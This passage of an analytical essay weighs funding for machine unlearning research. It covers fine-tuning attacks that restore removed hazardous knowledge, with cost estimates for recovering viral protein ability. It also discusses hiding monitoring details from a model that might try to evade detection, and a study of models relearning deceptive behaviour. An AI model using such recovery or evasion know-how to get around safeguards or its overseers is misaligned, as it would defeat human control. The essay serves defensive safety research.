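| Test first, and make the grant only after a pass | +136,000 |

Testing first turns a bad grant into a reasonable one, because the funder pays the 600,000 dollars only 34% of the time. If the method passes the test, the chance that it will work rises from 20% to about 53%. The test would be worth buying if it costs up to 156,000 dollars.

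Testing first would not always be worthwhile. If the funder were already 90% sure the method would work, testing first would lower the expected gain from 1.2 million to about 1.1 million dollars, mainly because one good method in ten would fail the early test. A test also makes little sense when the grant costs about as much as the test, or when the idea is so new that there is no model to attack. One of Open Philanthropy's suggested projects, running the held-out facts test on methods not yet evaluated with it, is a cheap test a funder could pay for before making larger grants.

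### Should early research have to meet a threshold?

A funder should judge unlearning by what it could achieve, even though today's methods fail, because early research often produces poor results before good ones. The calculation above therefore uses the recovery cost that a finished method would impose.

Researchers can estimate the best possible result of knowledge removal in advance by measuring what it costs to teach the subject to a model that was never trained on it. If that costs 500 dollars, no improvement in removal methods would stop an attacker with 1,000 dollars.

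A method could exceed that limit only by also making the subject harder to learn. A well-informed attacker can undo many such slowdowns with little effort, so Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work needs methods that do not amount to controlling training speed.

Casper and colleagues list several ideas that may still be worth trying. Developers could apply tamper-resistance training for much longer or during pretraining, or train against a wider variety of attacks. They could also study models that are truly ignorant of a subject and use the findings to design better training objectives. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits. This seems to justify several small grants, with larger ones only for ideas that withstand an outside attack.

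### Will researchers tune their methods to the target?

Once a funder announces a measure, researchers have a reason to improve their score on it whether or not the model becomes safer. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* presents both a measure of how long relearning takes and an unlearning method designed to do well on it. This is fine if the measure reflects what a real attacker would have to spend. But the paper's mathematical bounds assume ordinary gradient descent and a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks do not generally have such a loss, and an attacker can use another training procedure.

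The held-out facts test is open to the same problem, because a researcher can run it repeatedly during development and keep the version that scores best against one fine-tuning recipe. Hossain and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by tuning a defence against a weak attack and then breaking it with a stronger one.

Abandoning common tests would probably make matters worse. Casper and colleagues worry that the current lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A better solution is to set a fixed goal and let attackers restore the facts by any means, as Open Philanthropy did. A funder could also set aside part of each grant for an outside team to attack the finished model, using facts and settings its developers had never seen.

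### Is it enough to stop weak attackers?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so defenders can only hope to make that fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that this is worth doing. They concede that removal may not stop an attacker with unlimited resources, but they expect progress on removal to reduce the threat from the vast majority of realistic attackers, whose resources are limited.

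The simple model partly supports Siddiqui and colleagues' claim about most attackers. In two of its three cases, a higher recovery cost stopped the attacker with 1,000 dollars. People with small budgets may also be the ones a model would help most, since a well-funded group can hire experts. But the argument fails if people with small budgets can download another model with the same knowledge, or if a richer group publishes a restored copy. The claim depends on how often either would happen, which Siddiqui and colleagues don't estimate.

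Making removed knowledge somewhat harder to recover can also prevent accidents. Rosati and colleagues separate the problem of determined attackers from what they call the safety regime, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and make existing safeguards harder to erode. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless text has no reason to look for a way around the defence. Their method takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model. A developer might reasonably use a method this quick even though it would not stop an expert. That is a reason to adopt an existing tool, but only a weak reason to spend millions developing new ones.

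### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues make a broader case for this research. They define capability control as setting limits on what a model can do that hold in every context, even when someone tries to get around them. Alignment aims to make a model follow human intentions and values, which often require different behavior in different situations. A question about pathogens may be appropriate in a classroom and dangerous elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by disguising harmful requests as educational. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal should be unavailable whatever reason the user gives.

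If they are right, a funder should not reject knowledge removal just because alignment training is improving. A perfectly obedient model would still be dangerous if its user wanted to misuse it, and an attacker with the weights can train away its refusals.

But the argument does not show how much of the money unlearning should get. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including control of the training data, changes to the model, and filters around the finished system. For open-weight models, they consider control of the training data the most robust, because users can remove the filters and fine-tuning can gradually undo changes to the weights. A funder who accepted their whole position might therefore put more money into data filtering and less into unlearning.

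Siddiqui and colleagues also answer the separate objection that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous part without damaging the model's general reasoning. They reply that imperfect removal still makes the knowledge more expensive to recover. Whether it becomes expensive enough still depends on $C$, $A$ and $B$.

### Hiding information from the model itself

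The case for removing knowledge of how companies monitor AI systems is different, because the adversary is the model itself. A model trying to avoid detection would normally be running on its developer's computers, with no budget of its own and no opportunity to fine-tune itself, so the cost of a relearning attack would be a poor measure of how well the removal worked.

The held-out facts test is better suited to removing knowledge of how a developer monitors its model than to removing knowledge of biological weapons. The test assumes an attacker who has the weights but not the missing information, and a model trying to work out how it is monitored is in much the same position. If skilled researchers cannot extract the facts by fine-tuning, the model is less likely to recall them by reasoning. A funder who cares mainly about this use could reasonably keep Open Philanthropy's criterion and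 ignore how much work it takes to teach the model the facts again.

The model might still look up a published description of monitoring if it has web access, find one in the documents it is working on, or guess the general approach from what it knows about computer security. These are its easiest alternatives, and the developer would have to restrict them too. Open Philanthropy's suggested project on inferred facts is relevant because a model may have worked out how monitoring operates without reading a description of it.

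Fabien Roger, whose argument Open Philanthropy cites, thinks knowledge removal could help while AI systems are first becoming both very useful and dangerous. He doesn't expect removal to contain a radically superintelligent system, because more capable systems can rediscover more of what their developers removed. Removal works best for details that a model cannot easily infer, such as which of several possible checks a company runs on a given day.

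## Evidence that would reverse the pessimism about unlearning

Pessimism about unlearning can mean any of three claims:

- Current methods applied after pretraining fail when an attacker fine-tunes the model.
- No method applied after pretraining can succeed.
- Even complete removal would not stop a serious attacker.

Each claim would take different evidence to overturn, and researchers who sound equally gloomy often hold different ones.

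### Who holds which view

The most common view is that current methods fail. Barez and colleagues argue that these methods typically mask an ability and leave most of the neural patterns behind it intact. They add that methods built to withstand fine-tuning greatly reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. But they treat resistance to relearning as an open problem rather than a hopeless one, and ask for better techniques and benchmarks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, repeats that fine-tuning on a small dataset can quickly bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge.

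Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group of 37 specialists in machine learning, law and policy, are gloomier about the future. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, they consider it unlikely that technical solutions will improve significantly "anytime soon". Their forecast has no date or probability, and it doesn't rule out eventual success. Fabien Roger comes closer to claiming impossibility, since he thinks strong resistance is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources.

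Bogen and colleagues also give the fullest argument that complete removal would not be enough. A model can produce something that resembles the removed material even if its developer retrained it without that material. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some people had licensed their own photographs of the character. A language model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which no developer would want to remove. It could also explain the difficult steps of a dangerous recipe that a user already has.

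These examples show that removal offers no guarantee, but a funder needs to know how hard it is to get around. Mickey Mouse is easy to reconstruct because the character appears in many photographs and a rough likeness is enough. An unpublished laboratory result may be much harder to reconstruct. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits, and leave open whether a search engine would have helped the user just as much. Siddiqui and colleagues agree that each kind of safeguard has its own weaknesses when used alone, but conclude that developers should combine several.

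Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the "target case" of unlearning as "pessimistic". This label describes how difficult a situation the research is meant to help with, so it isn't a verdict on unlearning itself. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, has the same label. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the one critique they list under unlearning is about the tests.

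*Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) warns that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. This weakens some of the evidence against current methods, but not the held-out facts test or the attacks that used only harmless text, so the case against older methods such as RMU still holds.

### What filtering and distillation change

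Data filtering shows that a model can be useful and still lack knowledge of a subject. It does not refute the claim that current post-training methods fail, because a developer has to apply it before the model learns the material. Selective gradient masking shows that a model can also be useful and lack that knowledge when its pretraining data included the unwanted text. Neither result shows that a developer can cheaply remove the knowledge from a finished model.

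The claim that no post-training method can succeed is false if taken literally, because a developer can discard the weights and train again on filtered text. The claim is interesting only with a limit on compute, for example a tenth of what the original pretraining used. UNDO, a distillation method, weakens the claim slightly because it matched retraining in small models, but it used far more compute than such a limit would allow.

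One clear success within the cost limit would refute the claim that unlearning is impossible. Repeated failures could make the claim more plausible but never prove it. An experiment showing that a current method works would therefore also show that unlearning is possible.

None of this affects the claim that complete removal would not stop serious attackers. At best, filtering and distillation produce a model that never learned the subject, and an attacker can still train the model on it.

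### An experiment that would show that a method works

A convincing result would be a recovery ratio near 1, say 0.8 or more, on a model with at least several billion weights. The treatment should cost no more than a tenth as much as retraining and leave general ability almost unchanged. Outside researchers should run the attacks, with full knowledge of the method and time to adapt to it.

O'Brien and colleagues have already released filtered and unfiltered models with 6.9 billion weights, so the most expensive part of this experiment is done. Another team could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, then attack the treated and filtered models in the same way. A tenth of the estimated pretraining cost is about 42,000 dollars, far more than most unlearning methods would cost.

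The attacks would have to be longer than the original ones, because the filtered models were still resisting after 305 million tokens. The test would also need more questions, because the unfiltered model scored only 8 or 9 percentage points higher than the filtered ones on the 868 harder biology questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

A method could achieve a good recovery ratio just by slowing down fine-tuning, so convincing evidence would also need to show that held-out facts stay lost and that the treated model still learns unrelated subjects at a normal speed. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a step to existing unlearning methods and tests them on Llama-3.2-3B. The step reduced recovery of the forgotten material and improved the model's ability to learn to classify news articles, so the resistance did not come from making the model harder to train in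 general.

The attackers also need to target the method's particular weaknesses. An attacker who knew how Xiao and colleagues' method works could try a training procedure that takes larger steps along the low-variance directions the method targets. The theory behind the method assumes that training is approximately linear and that the attacker's text has the same main directions as the forgotten text, but a real attacker doesn't have to satisfy either assumption. Xiao and colleagues tried one adaptive attack but left jailbreaks and quantization (storing the weights less precisely) for future work.

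Their result held across several settings. On biology, accuracy after the attack stayed between 24% and 27% whether they removed 4, 8, 16 or 32 shared directions, but rose to 36.7% when they removed only two. The method is therefore a good candidate for an outside test, which should continue after release. The team published no treated models, so other researchers would have to repeat the unlearning before they could attack the resulting model. A developer could instead release a model treated to forget a harmless subject and offer a reward for recovering the knowledge.

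The tests should also go beyond multiple choice. Bogen and colleagues point out that WMDP can't measure how well a model reasons about hazardous information that the user supplies. In better tests, the model would have to find the mistake in a failed experiment or combine several papers into a plan, using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject.

Finally, researchers should repeat the experiment on several model sizes, and the recovery ratio should not fall as models grow. They should also publish the absolute recovery cost, because different measures can show different trends. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from 3-fold to 20-fold with model size, but the text needed for recovery stayed between about 0.010% and 0.017% of the pretraining text, with no upward trend.

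### Results from the second half of 2026

Several newer results come from the right kind of method but fall short of this standard. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, the added step reduced recovery for every unlearning method tested, even when the attacker changed all the weights. But recovery still rose when a larger share of the attacker's text covered the forgotten material. The people who designed the step also ran the attacks.

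*BLADE* (2026) shows that a high score before an attack doesn't guarantee resistance to it. On one part of the TOFU benchmark, its method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and remaining ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Both methods deteriorated after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. This shows that restoring the knowledge took little training, but not that the knowledge was still hidden in the model, because the fine-tuning data contained the forgotten answers.

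An attack that is slightly too small can also make unlearning look more robust than it is. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a version of the reasoning model QwQ trained to resist relearning. The model behaved deceptively in about 4% of test cases after fine-tuning on ten pairs of examples, and in about 85% after 25 pairs. The experiment tested a behaviour, which is probably easier to restore than a body of facts, but a test of knowledge removal could also stop too early.

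*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* tested every model with the same small attack, which used only 50 documents and a learning rate at the low end of the usual range. It acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them. Its results are useful for ranking methods, but they don't measure the resources a determined attacker would need.

*Distance Is Not Enough* proposes a way to predict resistance without running an attack. The method checks whether unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter for the forgotten material and left alone those that matter for everything else. A funder could use it to choose which models to test first, but would still need to run the test, because a new kind of attack might not follow the pattern the prediction relies on.

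None of these results includes a recovery ratio near 1 from outside attackers on a large model. They have weakened the pessimism about current methods since 2024, mainly because of Xiao and colleagues' work from May, but they haven't reversed it.

### Why it matters who ran the test

A developer's report of success is weak evidence because developers often report success with methods that later fail. Bayes' rule shows how weak. Let $W$ mean that a method works and $E$ be a report that it survived an attack. Then

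$$P(W \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(E \mid W)\,P(W) + P(E \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}.$$

Suppose a funder starts with a 5% probability that a new method works. All the numbers here are invented. If the method works, its developer will report success 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the developer will still report success half the time, because the attacks were too weak. The report raises the probability to

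$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 9\%.$$

Now suppose that an independent team attacks the method as hard as it can, and that a working method would survive 80% of the time and a failing one only 5% of the time. Survival would raise the probability that the method works from 5% to about 46%. The table shows two other outcomes, each starting from 5%.

| Evidence | Chance if the method works | Chance if it fails | Probability afterwards |
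|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports success | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| An outside team repeats the developer's attack, and the method survives | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10% |
| An independent team tries hard to break the method, and it survives | 0.8 | 0.05 | 46% |
| An independent team tries hard and breaks it | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1% |

The important figure is the ratio of the two chances, which is 1.8 for the developer's report and 16 for the hard independent test. The outside team has to look for new attacks. Repeating the developer's attack adds little, since a method that survived it once will probably survive it again.

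About five developers' reports would provide as much evidence as one hard independent test, but only if the developers' errors were unrelated. Developers often use similar attacks and miss the same weaknesses. A second hard test by another team would raise the probability from 46% to about 93%, again if the two teams' errors were unrelated.

The difference could determine whether a funder should make a grant. In the earlier example of a 600,000-dollar grant, a 9% chance that the method works gives an expected value of about 170,000 dollars, so the funder should refuse. A 46% chance raises the expected value to over 900,000 dollars, which is more than the grant costs.

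The chance that a failing method still gets a good report is hard to estimate, but the gap between claimed and confirmed resistance suggests that it isn't small. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a recent example, trains a model so that small changes to its weights won't undo the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* presents it as a way to resist relearning, but when Xiao and colleagues tested it, the improvement was inconsistent and general ability often fell. They were promoting a rival method, though, so they had little reason to find the best settings for this one. The most reliable testers would have no stake in the result.

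### Would complete removal stop an attacker?

The best new evidence deepens the pessimism. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences instead of text. They trained some on all the data and others without the viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins.

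They then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, until the models predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took, in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations). The last column uses the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and the 315 billion tokens used to pretrain each model.

| Weights | Computation to recover | Share of pretraining computation |
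|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.42% |

Even for the largest model, the computing cost only 47 to 79 dollars. Restoring a more practical ability, predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, cost even less. The largest model needed 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly 16 to 23 dollars, to match the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

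These models had never learned the material, so no removal method could have left less of it in them. For this subject, complete removal would not stop an attacker with $100, the skill to run the training, and the sequences, which are easy to get from a public database. Recovery did cost more as the models grew, both in dollars and relative to pretraining. Rathi and Radford had found that the relative cost fell, perhaps partly because their larger models were also trained on more text, while the protein models were all trained on the same amount of data.

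Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost less than 100 dollars. They take the reported 34 processor-hours to cover four attacks, which would make a single attack cost about 50 dollars instead of the 234 dollars estimated earlier. But O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as still resistant after those attacks, so the attacks may not have succeeded, and full recovery could cost more. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, which Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

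The protein results are more encouraging about Barez and colleagues' concern that models can rebuild removed knowledge from what remains. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations improved by 0.196, while the filtered model's improved by 0.071, about a third as much. On non-viral proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Greater size therefore made up for some of the missing data but not most of it, although the estimate for viral proteins is imprecise.

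### What would make removal worth having

Computing is too cheap to stop serious attackers, so to show that complete removal can stop them, researchers would have to measure what text and expertise cost. The total cost of recovery and the cost of the cheapest alternative to it would both have to exceed the attackers' budgets. Recovery cost would be the main obstacle only if it was the lower of the two.

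An experiment could measure the attacker's cost using a model that had never learned a harmless but specialised subject. Researchers would give several teams a coding agent and budgets of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000, but no training text. Some teams would include a specialist in the subject. Each team would have to find the text, train the model and use it to complete a practical task. The researchers would record everything each team spent, including working hours and failed runs.

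Other teams would attempt the same task with the same budgets but without the treated model. They could use search engines, other open models or paid advice. If neither they nor the teams with the treated model succeeded on 10,000 dollars, that would be good evidence that removal could stop attackers with that budget. If the teams without the treated model succeeded, its resistance would not matter, however expensive the removed knowledge was to restore.

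The result would depend largely on the subject chosen. Good text on medicine is easy to find, so an experiment on medicine would underestimate the cost of recovering knowledge of a subject with few published sources. The subject used as a stand-in should have about as much public text as the dangerous one and be as hard for a beginner to understand. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment as coding agents improve, because a result from 2026 could be out of date within a year.

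### What would deepen the pessimism

A mathematical proof could establish that no post-training method can succeed within a given cost. It would have to show that attackers can cheaply recover the knowledge after any treatment that is much cheaper than retraining and preserves general ability. Rosati and colleagues' proof covers only methods that slow down training. Bogen and colleagues' conceptual arguments show why removal can't guarantee safe outputs, but they don't set an upper bound on the cost of recovery.

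A successful outside attack on the best recent method would be less conclusive but could come much sooner. If a new training procedure brought held-out biology facts back in Xiao and colleagues' model, it would remove the most promising counterexample to the claim that current methods fail. It would also suggest that unlearning along minor directions hides knowledge instead of removing it, which would make other methods based on the same idea less credible.

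The result most damaging to the case for complete removal would be cheap recovery in a language model that had never learned the hazardous material. Researchers could test for this by continuing the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models until those models matched the unfiltered one. If this took ten times as much training, the computing would cost at most about 2,300 dollars. Even perfect unlearning would then offer little protection against anyone who had the hazardous text.

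Falling data costs would weaken the remaining defence. A simple test would be to fine-tune the same filtered model on two collections of text, one chosen by experts over several months and one gathered by a coding agent in a day. If both restored the knowledge equally well, obtaining the text would cost roughly as much as running the agent.
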